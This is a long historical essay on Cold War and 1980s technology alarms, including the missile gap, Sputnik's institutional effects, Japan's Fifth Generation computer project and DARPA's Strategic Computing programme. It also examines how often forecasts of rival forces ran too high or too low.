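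McCarthy agreed that knowledge engineering would grow in importance and that American industry had serious weaknesses. He joked that an American project matching the output of American universities would consist of 20 engineers and 20 lawyers. He objected to the "apocalyptic language" of Western computer scientists, which implied that only one country's computer industry could survive. In notes below a draft of the review he wrote, "It isn't a struggle to the death." He also warned against copying the moon programme. Apollo's managers could plan to the end because they did not need new scientific discoveries, and they cut whatever was not part of the plan. In AI, nobody could tell in advance which research would matter.

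Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT and an old friend of Feigenbaum's, was harsher. In The New York Review of Books of 27 October 1983, he compared the Japanese ambitions with a 1958 statement by Herbert Simon and Allen Newell that "there are now in the world machines that think" and that within the "visible future" these machines would handle the whole range of problems that human minds had tackled. If Simon and Newell had been right, he wrote, the Japanese would have had little left to do. The comparison gave readers a reason to doubt the Japanese goals, since two of the best-informed people in the field had already made the same claim and been wrong.

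Weizenbaum correctly expected the Japanese to build impressive machines over the next ten years, but none far ahead of American ones. He was wrong to call the ambition itself absurd, because computers now translate, converse and prove theorems. They learned to do so decades later, however, and mostly from huge quantities of data rather than from rules that experts had written.

Much of the review concerned other faults. Feigenbaum and McCorduck had said there were compelling reasons besides defence for a large American project, but Weizenbaum found only defence reasons in the rest of the book. He mentioned that Feigenbaum had co-founded two companies that sold AI software. He also objected that the book presented the whole Japanese programme as the result of visits to Feigenbaum's laboratory, and that it cited an argument by von Neumann against machine intelligence which, as far as Weizenbaum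 knew, did not exist. The exchange of letters that followed (Feigenbaum, McCorduck and Weizenbaum, December 1983) did not resolve the dispute. Feigenbaum and McCorduck called Weizenbaum "the Torquemada of computing" and said that the robot companion for the old, which had horrified him, was a joke. They did not answer his questions about sources.

### The problem of typing Japanese

J. Marshall Unger, a linguist who studied Japanese writing, gave a different explanation of why Japan wanted such computers. Written Japanese combines two sets of phonetic signs with several thousand characters of Chinese origin, called kanji. A few dozen keys are enough to type any English word, but kanji made typing, filing and data processing slow and expensive. In *The Fifth Generation Fallacy* (1987), Unger argued that Japan was betting on AI partly to escape this difficulty, and that the bet would fail because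 no amount of computing power would remove it.

The planning documents fit the argument quite well. JIPDEC's committee complained that existing computers restricted how people could enter information, and asked for machines that accepted speech, images and documents. MITI had spent about 22 billion yen between 1971 and 1980 on the character-recognition project that Cusumano describes, and some of that project's technology went into the Fifth Generation. Americans had no equivalent difficulty with input, so someone reading the plan in California might take a remedy for Japanese offices as a weapon against American industry, which is a form of mirror-imaging.

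The difficulty of typing kanji does not explain the whole project, however. Better typing did not require a thousand processors or a billion inferences a second, and the researchers chose logic programming more because of their scientific interests and Japan's wish to look original. Engineers also found a cheaper way to type Japanese. Toshiba built a Japanese word processor in the late 1970s, and ordinary machines that turned phonetic typing into kanji spread through Japanese offices during the 1980s. Unger was right that the Fifth Generation would not solve the typing problem, but he was too pessimistic about computers and kanji in general.

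### What the project had produced by 1992

The project ran for 11 years instead of ten because the ministry added a year for evaluation and improvements. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, put the total at 54.15 billion yen, or $416.54 million. In 2007 Feigenbaum remembered a plan for about $1 billion. He may have included money that planners hoped companies would add, but according to Furukawa the ministry covered the project's whole budget. At the exchange rate of the early 1980s, when a dollar bought well over 200 yen, 54.15 billion yen comes to less than $275 million.

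The researchers built their parallel machines. By Furukawa's figures, each processor in the last ones made about 200,000 inferences a second, so a thousand at full speed would have made 200 million. That is within the target range but only a fifth of its upper limit, and processors that share a problem seldom all work at full speed. Furukawa expected a machine the size of a large cabinet to reach a billion inferences a second around 2000. An official at JIPDEC wrote that the project had achieved its objectives "to a certain extent", which seems about right for the hardware.

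Journalists judged the project by the larger hopes for it. Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan* reprints a *New York Times* story of 5 June 1992 describing the project as "fizzling to a close having failed to meet many of its ambitious goals". The project's main commercial problem was that customers had turned to cheap standard processors and common operating systems such as Unix, while its software ran on special machines that hardly anyone outside Japan owned. Manufacturers of ordinary processors had far more customers to pay for improvements, and they soon caught up with the special machines. The Japanese government offered the software free to anyone, including foreigners, and then spent two more years adapting it to run on Unix.

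Kazuhiro Fuchi, who had led the project from the start, complained that critics had first called it reckless and now blamed it for missing its grand goals. He had a point, but his colleagues had published those goals themselves.

The project arguably succeeded as research. Prolog tries possible answers in order and backs up when one fails, which makes its programs hard to divide among processors. Kazunori Ueda designed a new language for the project, GHC, in which the computer commits to one rule once that rule's conditions are satisfied. This lets different parts of a program run at the same time, but programmers lost the automatic search that had made Prolog attractive for AI. Ueda's colleagues later wrote a complete operating system, PIMOS, in a language based on GHC, along with experimental programs for circuit design, theorem proving, genetic data analysis and legal reasoning.

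Shapiro (1992) reported that nearly every speaker at an evaluation workshop in Tokyo that June praised the language GHC and the operating system PIMOS. Most thought the hardware less important in the long run, and some called the large spending on it a mistake. But Shapiro cheerfully described the speakers as a "Logic Programming Mafia" who had come to persuade two ministry officials to keep the institute open. He wasn't neutral either, since one of his languages had been a starting point for Ueda's GHC. The praise is still credible, because the speakers also agreed about the project's weaknesses. Logic programming nevertheless remained a specialist field. The *FGCS Digital Archive* still offers the software, some of which no current computer can run.

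The *New York Times* also credited the project with training hundreds of engineers, perhaps thousands. Michard, reviewing the final conference in 1992, reported that the institute had grown from about 40 researchers to about 200, and Ishikawa counts around 100 young engineers. If the institute averaged about 100 places and companies replaced their people every three years, around 370 engineers passed through in 11 years. "Hundreds" is therefore credible, but "thousands" would have to include people who worked on the project inside their own companies.

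### Garvey's account of threats and promises

Garvey explains the alarm through the history of AI funding. In the 1950s and 1960s, AI researchers won generous support from ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, later called DARPA, by promising thinking machines. When the machines did not appear, the agency cut its funding in the early 1970s and the field lost its credibility. Garvey argues that Feigenbaum then replaced the promise with the threat of Japanese AI. Both were claims about the future, and officials who no longer believed that Americans could build intelligent machines might still pay to stop the Japanese from building them first.

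This fits the episode well. Feigenbaum said openly that he was writing for people who controlled research money. The warning depended on Congress believing in the technology he was trying to develop. Simon, who had supervised Feigenbaum's thesis, knew from the cybernetics panel how much money such an alarm could bring.

Garvey is less convincing on Feigenbaum's position, describing him as "starved of funding". In the oral history, Feigenbaum says that DARPA had always funded his research group strongly and that the National Institutes of Health paid for its computers. Promises about AI had also regained some value by 1983 because companies had begun paying for expert systems, as McCarthy noted in his review. Feigenbaum stood to gain from the alarm, but he was not desperate. Nothing in his later account suggests that he doubted the threat, and he seems to have believed in expert systems more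 than most of his colleagues did. The physicists who encouraged fears of a Soviet lead in engineers, by contrast, apparently doubted the numbers. Garvey shows that the warning was useful to Feigenbaum, but not that he made it for that reason.

Feigenbaum said that the book sold about 500,000 copies, including authorised and unauthorised translations, and that Senator Jeff Bingaman came to ask whether the United States was falling behind. He thought the book had "a huge influence" on Strategic Computing, the large programme that DARPA began in 1983, because it won over congressional staff. He was looking back after 24 years and may have overrated his own book, though he conceded that he could not take credit for the whole movement. Some of the response came too early for the book to have caused it. In 1982, American companies founded MCC, a joint research consortium, and a British committee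 recommended what became the Alvey programme, both in reaction to the conference in Tokyo.

A later paper, Garvey's (2020) *"AI for Social Good" and the First AI Arms Race*, calls the whole episode an arms race that lasted more than a decade. The term fits the Western governments, which did spend more because they feared a rival, better than it fits Japan. MITI's spending rose from under 3 billion yen a year to about 7 billion, but McCarthy had reported in 1983 that the project was already scheduled to grow.

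## How the alarms changed budgets and laws

Feigenbaum believed his book about Japan had helped persuade Congress to fund a large American computing programme. Governments have started many such programmes while fearing a rival, but the fear did not always cause them. Sometimes an alarm produces a programme that nobody had planned. More often it speeds up work already under way or helps officials win support for something they already wanted. Dates are the best guide to an alarm's effect, because it cannot have caused a plan drafted before it.

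### The Gaither report

The most famous report of the missile-gap years grew out of a question about fallout shelters. On 4 April 1957, six months before Sputnik, the National Security Council authorised several studies of how federal shelters would fit with other civil defence. More than ninety people took part in the study that led to the report, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on it. H. Rowan Gaither, a lawyer on RAND's board, led the study until September, when he fell ill and Robert Sprague took over. Wiesner, who later dismissed the cybernetics gap, sat on the steering committee.

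The Security Resources Panel took its report to the council on 7 November, four days after the launch of the second Sputnik. By then its members thought that protecting America's bombers from a surprise attack was more urgent than protecting civilians. *Deterrence & Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1957) proposed about $44 billion of extra spending over five years, when the whole defence budget was about $40 billion a year. About $19 billion would go to the most urgent measures, including 600 ICBMs instead of the 80 the Pentagon had planned. Most of the rest was for shelters. The panel wrote that existing civil defence would "afford no significant protection to the civil population" (quoted in War Room, the Army War College's online journal).

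The letter that opens the Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1976), a congressional reprint, places the report among the most influential documents in modern American strategy. Not all of its reasoning deserved that. In a passage on economics, the panel put Soviet output at more than a third of America's and growing half as fast again. Even if Soviet growth fell by 1980 to half its current rate, they wrote, Soviet output would then be more than half of America's. The Joint Committee on Defense Production reprinted this claim, but the arithmetic does not work. Suppose that American output grew by 4 per cent a year, and that Soviet growth slid evenly from 6 per cent to 3, an average of 4.5. If Soviet output started at 36 per cent of America's, its share after 23 years would be:

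0.36 × (1.045 ÷ 1.04)²³ ≈ 0.40

On the panel's own assumptions, the Soviet Union would hardly have caught up at all.

The report had less effect on spending than its reputation suggests. Eisenhower thought the proposals too expensive, and his advisers spent part of January 1958 discussing their economic consequences, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 351st Meeting of the National Security Council*. The council then mostly ordered further reports on air defence, retaliatory forces and shelters. The government never built shelters on anything like the proposed scale. But the *Washington Post* had obtained the secret findings in December 1957, and Symington and other Democrats used them against the president for the next three years.

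Eisenhower did spend more on missiles. He asked Congress for about $1.3 billion extra that January, and Bird and Bird count about a dozen strategic weapons programmes that the government started or accelerated after the Soviet successes of 1957. The alarm sped up the Atlas, Titan and Polaris missiles, which were already in development. The Minuteman comes closest to being a product of the alarm, since the Air Force won approval for it early in 1958. It was a smaller missile whose solid fuel let crews keep it ready to fire.

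### Kennedy's increases and McNamara's thousand missiles

Kennedy announced his first defence increases on 28 March 1961, seven weeks after McNamara told reporters that there was no missile gap and six months before the intelligence agencies agreed with him. Air Force testimony in *Missile Hearings* (1961) traces two changes in the missile programme to that announcement. According to *Promise and Power*, Shapley's biography of McNamara, Congress voted for higher defence spending three times that year. Southern Democrats controlled the main committees and thought defence should be nonpartisan. When McNamara asked an aide what number to put in one request, the aide answered "Seven", because that was the number George Mahon, the chairman of the House Appropriations Committee, wanted.

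The missile gap explains only part of these increases. By July Kennedy had asked for about $6 billion more than Eisenhower's last budget, and more than half of that came in a single request during the Berlin crisis, mainly for troops and conventional weapons. Republicans called the gap the "grand deception of the 1960 campaign". Time's *The Missile Gap Flap* argued, like Wohlstetter, that surviving an attack mattered more than matching Soviet missile numbers.

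McNamara made the important decision on missile numbers after the missile gap had collapsed. In late September 1961, *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* put the Soviet force at 25 to 50 launchers, and that week's new national estimate put it at 10 to 25. McNamara still recommended 900 Minutemen in underground silos by mid-1967, rising to 1,100 two years later. The Air Force and Navy wanted far more.

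| By mid-1967 | McNamara | Air Force and Navy |
|---|---|---|
| Minutemen in silos | 900 | 2,300 |
| Mobile Minutemen | 100 | 300 |
| Polaris missiles on submarines | 656 | 720 |
| All ICBMs and Polaris missiles | 1,887 | 3,569 |
| Soviet urban industry destroyed after a Soviet first strike, middle case | 79% | 79% |
| Hardened Soviet ICBM sites destroyed, middle case | 7% | 25% |

The services' plan would have cost about $10 billion more over five years. McNamara objected that the extra weapons would destroy very little more. He was right about cities and industry, but the bigger force would have destroyed noticeably more Soviet missile sites and airfields. His better objection was that the United States almost certainly could not build a force large enough to disarm the Soviet Union, and that trying might provoke an arms race.

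The calculation still depended heavily on future Soviet missiles. McNamara's list for 1967 had between 1,350 and 2,200 targets, of which 400 to 1,100 were hardened ICBM sites. He admitted there was no evidence that the Soviet Union was hardening its missiles, but thought it "such a logical choice" that he had to allow for it. He was mirror-imaging, though his guess turned out to be right. He had also worked out that American factories could add Minutemen within about 26 months if the Soviet force grew faster than expected, so he could have planned for fewer missiles at the start.

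Officials looked at the numbers again in late 1963. Gordon, in *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9*, the budget director's advice to the new president, attached these estimates of the damage that American forces would do in 1969:

| Minutemen | Soviet industry destroyed, expected case | Soviet industry destroyed, pessimistic case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57% | 30% |
| 950 | 82% | 50% |
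| 1,200 | 89% | 53% |
| 1,400 | 90% | 54% |

In a paper that the State Department has published, officials argued for 950 Minuteman missiles rather than 1,200. They put the probability that all the unfavourable assumptions would come true at less than 2 per cent and asked, "How much insurance against this unlikely contingency should we buy?" In the expected case, bombers and submarines would have destroyed more than half of Soviet industry even without any Minutemen.

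Politics set a minimum size for the missile force. Gordon told Johnson that a slower build-up "may now be acceptable to the Congress and the public", provided the president backed it strongly. The journalist David Halberstam reported that when White House advisers argued that 450 missiles would do as well as 950, McNamara agreed, but said that 950 was the fewest he could take to Congress "without getting murdered". Halberstam's account is second-hand, but Gordon's remark is consistent with it. The force settled at 1,000 missiles, the level in the later memorandum *Recommended FY67 71 SRF*.

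The false alarm led to the 1,000 Minutemen only indirectly. McNamara knew the gap was false and turned down most of what the Air Force wanted. But years of warnings had taught Congress to expect large numbers, and 1,000 missiles looked restrained next to a request for 2,300. By 1966 he was justifying new missiles with several warheads each as a hedge against a "higher-than-expected" Soviet threat, so the number of warheads kept rising after the number of missiles stopped.

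### Whether the build-up provoked the Soviet one

Khrushchev's bluff backfired by encouraging the United States to build missiles that he could not match for years. In October 1961 Gilpatric announced the American lead in a speech. Seven months later Khrushchev decided to put medium-range missiles in Cuba, within reach of American cities, which was a quick way to narrow that lead. He also wanted to protect Fidel Castro, and historians disagree over how much each motive counted.

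By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more ICBM launchers than the United States. McNamara had expected some reaction. In 1961 he wrote that Soviet decisions would "be influenced by our own decisions". In a September 1967 speech in San Francisco, he said that with better information about Soviet plans, "we simply would not have needed to build as large a nuclear arsenal". He described the two countries as caught in a cycle of action and reaction.

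Others doubted that each side was only reacting to the other. In the 1970s Wohlstetter argued that American intelligence had underestimated Soviet missile deployments for much of the 1960s, while American spending on strategic weapons was falling. If the Soviet Union had only been reacting, it should have slowed down when the Americans did. Harold Brown, Carter's defense secretary, made a similar point: "When we build, they build; when we cut, they build."

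The timing supports a view between these two. The successor to the SS-6 was already on the launch pad in October 1960, before Kennedy's election, so Soviet leaders meant to deploy ICBMs in some quantity whatever he did. They approved the SS-11, the cheap missile that made up most of their later force, in the spring of 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis and after the first Minutemen had entered service. The American build-up probably made the Soviet one larger and faster, but did not start it. The officials who wanted 950 Minutemen thought that cutting 250 of them would not change Soviet plans, since either force would lead the Soviet Union to harden and disperse its missiles. American restraint might have mattered more in 1958 than in 1963.

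### What Sputnik paid for

Three new institutions or laws followed Sputnik within a year, and each had a different relation to the alarm.

The Defense Department created the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) in February 1958, with initial funding of about $520 million, to run space and missile research that the armed services were fighting over. Nobody had planned such an agency before the Sputnik launch, so in this case the alarm was the cause. Within about two years ARPA had lost its space work to other bodies and had to find other work. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) describes how it turned to promising research that others would not fund. Its computing office, which the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider set up in 1962, supported interactive computing and then ARPANET, the network from which the internet developed.

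Sputnik also led to the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA), which opened in October 1958. It took over an older aeronautics agency with about 8,000 employees and a budget of about $100 million a year. By 1966 NASA was spending nearly $6 billion a year, over 4 per cent of the federal budget. Most of that growth came from Kennedy's decision in May 1961 to send astronauts to the moon, which followed Gagarin's flight and the failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. Roland and Shiman tell a story that Wiesner suggested a desalination programme instead, and that Kennedy called him a great scientist but a lousy politician. The Soviet lead in manned flight was real in 1961, and with Apollo Kennedy chose to compete in the field where the Soviets had done best.

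The National Defense Education Act, which Eisenhower signed in September 1958, is the clearest case of an alarm helping to pass a law that its supporters already wanted. Members of Congress had tried for years to pass federal aid to education and had failed, partly because opponents feared federal control of schools. Sputnik and the supposed shortage of engineers let supporters argue that the country needed the aid for its defence. The act authorised about $1 billion over four years, including $295 million for student loans, 5,500 graduate fellowships, and money for teaching science, mathematics and foreign languages. The student loans continued for decades under a different name.

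The rapid growth also left some physicists without jobs. Universities had trained them on the assumption that federal money would keep rising, and when it fell at the end of the 1960s, the job market collapsed. In 1971 more than a thousand applicants registered with the physicists' job placement service, which had about fifty jobs to offer.

### Strategic Computing before and after the Japanese threat

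DARPA's Strategic Computing programme began with Robert Kahn, who had helped design ARPANET and had run the agency's computing office since 1979. Kahn thought that the budget cuts of the 1970s had left American universities with more talent than money, and that advances in chips, computer design and AI were ready to be combined. He took the idea to Robert Cooper, DARPA's new director, in the autumn of 1981, just as Japan was presenting its Fifth Generation project in Tokyo.

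In September 1982 Kahn finished a draft that proposed spending between $648 million and $730 million over six years. Feigenbaum and McCorduck's book came out later, so it cannot have inspired the draft. Kahn did not get the idea from the Japanese plan either, but he used the plan to justify the size of his request. He argued that the Japanese meant to spend five times as much as the Americans on general AI technology and would lead the field by the 1990s.

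Cooper liked the idea but thought nobody in Congress would support it. Members and their staff had told him that they wanted a clear return for hundreds of millions of dollars, and he wanted the plan to name specific military machines and give dates for them. Kahn wanted to build up research and see what uses it made possible. He compared demands for a list of results to asking the explorers Lewis and Clark what they were going to find.

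Roland and Shiman follow the proposal through its revisions:

| Version | Main rival | What it offered |
|---|---|---|
| September 1982 | Japan | Research in chips, computers and AI, with military uses mostly left for later |
| May 1983 | The Soviet Union | The same research, plus a pilot's assistant, a battle management system and an unmanned underwater vehicle |
| October 1983 | None singled out in the opening summary | The same kinds of machine with a land vehicle in place of the underwater one, and ten years of dated milestones |

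While Kahn was in hospital, Cooper had a team under the computer scientist Lynn Conway write the last version. Kahn found it "inflammatory" and agreed to supply the timelines only if the document carried nobody's name. In *Strategic Computing* (1983), DARPA asked for $50 million, $95 million and $150 million in the first three years and about $600 million over five. It now described the military machines as "pulling" the technology forward, which reversed Kahn's logic.

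In private meetings on Capitol Hill, Cooper invoked Japan again. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he said later. He and Kahn had visited the Japanese project and thought it was well behind American work and heading in the wrong direction. Cooper claimed he had made his trip to collect material for the argument. He had a receptive audience. Feigenbaum had already alarmed one House committee, and Anthony Battista, a senior aide on another, complained that DARPA seemed indifferent to the Japanese threat and recommended spending more than the agency had requested. Reagan signed the funding into law in December 1983.

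Cooper, the agency's director, was thus using a threat that he did not believe in, though he did believe in the programme. The evidence comes from Cooper himself, and it is stronger evidence of deliberate exaggeration than anything in Feigenbaum's case.

### What the timelines did to the research

The best-known of the promised machines was the Autonomous Land Vehicle, an eight-ton robot truck that Martin Marietta built near Denver. The plan called for it to eventually cross 50 kilometres of open country at up to 60 kilometres an hour, scouting and avoiding obstacles by itself. Its vision system would have to run at least 10 billion instructions a second, when ordinary computers managed 30 or 40 million. The engineers therefore needed a computer about 250 times faster than any they had, and the deadline was already set.

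The first demonstration took place on schedule in May 1985. DARPA then added a less formal test each year to preview the technology for the next public demonstration. Following a road was much harder than expected, because shadows, patches of fresh asphalt and autumn sun on polished pebbles made the road hard to detect with cameras. Under pressure to meet each date, Martin's engineers chose whatever would pass the next test. One program for finding the road assumed that the ground was perfectly flat. Another company's program for avoiding obstacles worked only on roads, and engineers could not try it in a car park. The team ran more than 400 tests in the two months before one demonstration.

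DARPA had also meant the truck to serve as a laboratory for university researchers, but rehearsals for demonstrations left too little time for that. Chuck Thorpe of Carnegie Mellon University worried that the programme's scientific aims would be "subverted in favor of engineering and demos". His colleagues offered to build two other vehicles for less than $1.2 million, and DARPA's computing managers backed the proposal, partly because researchers' failures there would not be public. DARPA eventually cancelled the truck, but Carnegie Mellon's Navlab vehicles were still in use when Roland and Shiman published.

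Milestones can help. Speech recognition and language programs met or beat the ambitious targets of 1983, and without deadlines an agency can fund weak projects indefinitely. The truck project ran into trouble because its managers had fixed dates for discoveries. McCarthy had warned against this in 1983, when he advised Americans not to copy the moon programme.

Two members of a Defense Science Board panel gave a similar warning in 1984. Robert Everett, who had worked on America's first computerised air defence system, and Frederick Brooks, who had led the software for IBM's main computers, doubted that AI was as ready as DARPA thought. Brooks feared "wasting a generation of our brightest young scientists" on problems that were not ready to be solved, but the panel endorsed the programme.

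DARPA spent almost exactly $1 billion between 1983 and 1993 without producing the machine intelligence it had promised. The work led to useful computers with many processors, a service that made experimental chips for universities, and planning software that supporters credited with saving enough in the 1991 Gulf War to repay all the money spent on AI. Roland and Shiman conclude that the programme was "a pot of money" for research, more or less what Kahn had wanted.

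### MCC, Alvey and ESPRIT

American companies reacted to Japan without waiting for DARPA. Early in 1982 William Norris, the chairman of Control Data Corporation, called eighteen industry leaders to a meeting in Orlando, and the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) opened the next year with nineteen member companies. The fee to join was $150,000 at first and later $1 million. Members then chose which research to fund and had exclusive use of the resulting patents for three years. They invested about $300 million over eight years. IBM and AT&T stayed out, perhaps because the antitrust cases against them had only recently ended.

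MCC's research had modest commercial results, and its members closed it in 2000. Its Cyc project, which tried to write down common sense as rules a computer could use, became a separate company. MCC's effect on the law may have lasted longer. In 1984 Congress cut antitrust damages for joint research ventures to a third of the normal level, and companies registered more than 170 such ventures by 1991.

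Britain's Alvey programme came more directly from the Tokyo conference. A committee under John Alvey of British Telecom reported in 1982, and the programme ran from 1983 to about 1988 with £200 million from the government and £150 million from industry. It got companies and universities to work together, but it did not stop the decline of the British computer industry, and ministers refused to pay for a successor on the scale industry wanted.

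Discussions that led to the European Community's ESPRIT programme began before the Fifth Generation alarm. The industry commissioner, Étienne Davignon, had been talking to large electronics companies about joint research since about 1980, and the companies were as worried about IBM as about Japan. The Fifth Generation helped Davignon and the companies win agreement for the programme. The first phase, from 1984 to 1988, cost about 1.5 billion ecus, the Community's accounting currency, and the companies paid half. Later phases ran until 1998. As with Alvey, researchers across Europe learned to collaborate, but European firms kept falling behind in computers.

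At the exchange rates of the time, Alvey cost roughly $0.5 billion and the first phase of ESPRIT roughly $1.2 billion. Adding the American programmes gives a rough total for the response to Japan:

1.0 + 0.3 + 0.5 + 1.2 = $3.0 billion

This is about seven times the $417 million that Japan's government spent on the project. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the Western programmes covered much more than logic programming and some of their backers had other rivals in mind. But it shows how much larger the reactions were than the project that prompted them.

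### Whether a false alarm can be useful

The argument for false alarms is that they lead a country to fund things it should have funded anyway. Legislators tend to underfund research whose benefits are distant and shared by everybody, and a foreign threat makes them spend more. The exaggerated engineer gap helped secure funding for the education of hundreds of thousands of students, and fear of Soviet science led to the creation of the agency that funded ARPANET. Simon had this in mind when he joked that the cybernetics panel had been too honest for its own good.

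The defence is strong for general support, such as student loans or a chip-making service, which is useful whether or not the threat exists, but weak for anything designed to match the threat. The last few hundred Minuteman missiles added almost nothing to American security, by the Budget Bureau's figures, and gave the Soviet Union some reason to respond. ARPA's best results are also poor evidence for the value of alarm, because they came after the agency had lost the work it was created to do in response to Sputnik.

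It is hard to say how much of the money would have come without the exaggeration. Kahn had a serious case before Japan became part of it, but George Heilmeier, a DARPA director in the 1970s, had turned Licklider down when Licklider asked for funds largely on trust. Without the alarm over Japan, Kahn might well have got a smaller programme with fewer deadlines.

False alarms can also reduce the trust that later requests depend on. A legislator who remembers the last exaggerated threat has reason to discount a real one. Strategic Computing ended in a second period of disappointment with AI, after the one in the 1970s.

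A funder can learn from such an episode only if somebody checks what the money bought. DARPA dropped the goal of machine intelligence around 1990 and moved its computing research under a new title, high performance computing. It commissioned Roland and Shiman's history of Strategic Computing, then withdrew its support before they had finished. The official who first decided to cancel the history thought that a favourable one would look like a whitewash and that the agency's enemies would use an unfavourable one. Roland and Shiman recommend that Congress require a review of any project on this scale, but Congress never asked for one on Strategic Computing.

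## How often announced plans are fulfilled

Analysts can review a rival's plans in the same way as their own government's programmes, by comparing what was announced with what was later done. Without that comparison, they may conclude from the false alarms that foreign plans mostly fail. American officials came close to assuming this about Soviet missiles in the 1960s, and the Soviet build-up went well past their forecasts.

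### Forecasts that ran too low

Each year the defense secretary sent Congress a posture statement, which defended the military budget and included forecasts of Soviet forces. *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (Wohlstetter, 1974) collects all 51 long-term forecasts of Soviet missiles and bombers from the 1962 to 1972 statements that had come due by mid-1972. Each forecast gave a low and a high figure. The actual Soviet force exceeded the middle of the range 49 times and the high figure 42 times.

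| Weapon | Number of forecasts | Middle forecast as a share of the actual force | Middle forecast of new construction as a share of the actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 11 | 67% | 33% |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 15 | 74% | 47% |
| Heavy bombers | 14 | 91% | not calculated |
| Medium bombers | 11 | 77% | not calculated |

The last column is the harder test because Wohlstetter excluded launchers already under construction. American intelligence could see those and knew that an ICBM site took about a year and a half to finish, so predicting them needed little judgment. The Soviet Union went on to build about three times as many additional ICBM launchers as the forecasters expected.

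The intelligence agencies made the same mistake. *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8–63*, issued in October 1963 and printed in Foreign Relations of the United States, projected 400 to 700 operational Soviet ICBM launchers by mid-1969. Analysts thought the Soviet economy could hardly pay for a large missile force, a space race and missile defences all at once. That March, in *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63*, they had found no sign that Moscow was trying to match American numbers. The Soviet force reached 720 launchers in October 1967, passing the top of the range almost two years early. According to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72*, analysts had failed to see how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to catch up. In the 1960s they underestimated the Soviet force by about as many launchers as they had overestimated it in the decade before, though the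 error was a much smaller share of the force.

Wohlstetter thought that embarrassment over the missile gap had pushed officials to the opposite extreme. Mirror-imaging also made the Soviet Union look weaker than it was, because officials assumed that its leaders shared a view popular among American strategists, that a few hundred missiles able to destroy cities were enough. In April 1965, when the Soviet Union had about 200 ICBMs, McNamara told a magazine there was "no indication" that it wanted a force as large as America's.

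American analysts had made a similar mistake during the missile gap. According to Garthoff's "Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities", a chapter in a CIA collection, they expected the Soviet Union to stop at about 250 launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles, but it built 709. They also expected about 700 medium jet bombers, and by 1960 there were more than twice as many. These weapons could reach Europe and Asia, but most could not reach the United States. The Americans called those regions "peripheral", but Soviet leaders did not see them that way because American nuclear bases there were close to their borders.

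### The replies to Wohlstetter

*Foreign Policy* printed several replies with the second part of Wohlstetter's article, *Rivals, But No "Race"* (1974). Morton Halperin and Jeremy Stone, who supported arms control, wrote that nobody believed American estimates were always too high. They argued that Americans were slow to believe the Soviet Union could invent something, then too quick to assume it could mass-produce it, and then surprised by how long production went on. This sequence fits the ICBM record from 1957 to 1970 better than any general rule about overestimating or underestimating.

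Halperin and Stone also objected that Wohlstetter counted missiles but left out their quality. The Pentagon had expected Soviet missiles to carry several accurate warheads sooner than they did. It had also warned in 1967 that China might test a long-range missile that year and deploy a significant number by the mid-1970s. By 1974 the defense secretary was predicting 20 to 30 Chinese ICBMs by the end of the decade. Officials had used these warnings to justify American missile defenses.

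Paul Nitze, a former Pentagon official, described the largest overestimate. He recalled that in the early 1960s analysts had expected the Soviet Union to build about 2,000 long-range anti-missile interceptors and 6,000 to 8,000 short-range ones. By 1974 it had fewer than 100 long-range interceptors and no short-range ones. But Nitze thought the Soviets had given up partly because American missiles with several warheads would have overwhelmed such defences. If he was right, the American response to the forecast helped make it wrong. Any count of unfulfilled plans has to allow for those that failed because a rival took them seriously.

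The columnist Joseph Alsop, who had popularised the missile gap, argued for building missiles as insurance. By his count, about 30 per cent of the intelligence community still feared a gap in October 1960, so he reasoned that doing nothing meant taking a 30 per cent chance of national destruction. A small chance of disaster can justify a large expense, but the share of officers who hold a belief is not the probability that it is true. American missiles, unlike insurance on a house, could also increase the danger, because they gave the Soviet Union some reason to build more.

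Paul C. Warnke, a former defence official, argued in "Apes on a Treadmill" (1975) that a numerical lead in nuclear weapons was worth nothing, and that the United States should pause some programmes and see whether Moscow did the same. *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy* (Warnke, 2019), an account by his grandson, points out that he did not dispute Wohlstetter's research. A later essay in The New York Review of Books did dispute it, claiming that the Soviet threat had seldom exceeded the worst-case estimate. That is wrong for launcher numbers in the 1960s, since the Soviet force exceeded the high forecast four times out of five.

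The 51 forecasts are not independent, however, because a secretary who underestimated the force for 1970 in one year's statement was likely to do so again in the next. They amount to a few mistakes repeated over ten years. Wohlstetter also began his count in 1962, just after the overestimates of the missile gap had ended. He had good reasons for choosing those years, but a count that began in 1957 would have looked more mixed.

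Wohlstetter hoped that nobody would "swing" from understatement to the opposite extreme, but the estimates did. Pavel Podvig argues in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) that the United States seriously overestimated the Soviet ICBM force of the 1970s. Some intelligence projections put the force at up to 14,000 warheads by the mid-1980s. When the two governments exchanged figures for an arms treaty in 1990, it had about 6,600.

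### What Soviet leaders claimed and what they had

In *Soviet Strategic Deception, 1955-1981*, Michael Mihalka (1982) compared public Soviet claims with actual forces and proposed the rule that Soviet leaders boasted when they were weak and played down their strength when they were strong.

| Date | What Soviet leaders said or showed | What existed |
|---|---|---|
| July 1955 | 28 or 29 heavy bombers over Moscow | About ten in service |
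| January 1960 | Enough rockets to wipe any attacker "from the face of the earth" | 4 ICBM launchers that summer |
| January 1960 | Armed forces of 3.6 million | About 3.6 million, when American analysts estimated 4.3 million |
| 11 September 1962 | No need to station missiles outside the Soviet Union | The first missiles for Cuba had landed three days earlier |
| Mid-1960s | Missile defences and a "global rocket" in parades | Systems mostly still in development |
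| About 1970 | Equality with the United States | More than 1,400 ICBM launchers, well above the American number |

The first half of the rule holds up well, but the second is doubtful. The United States still had more nuclear warheads in total around 1970, so "equality" was a fair description. Mihalka also concedes that there is little direct evidence of a deliberate programme of deception.

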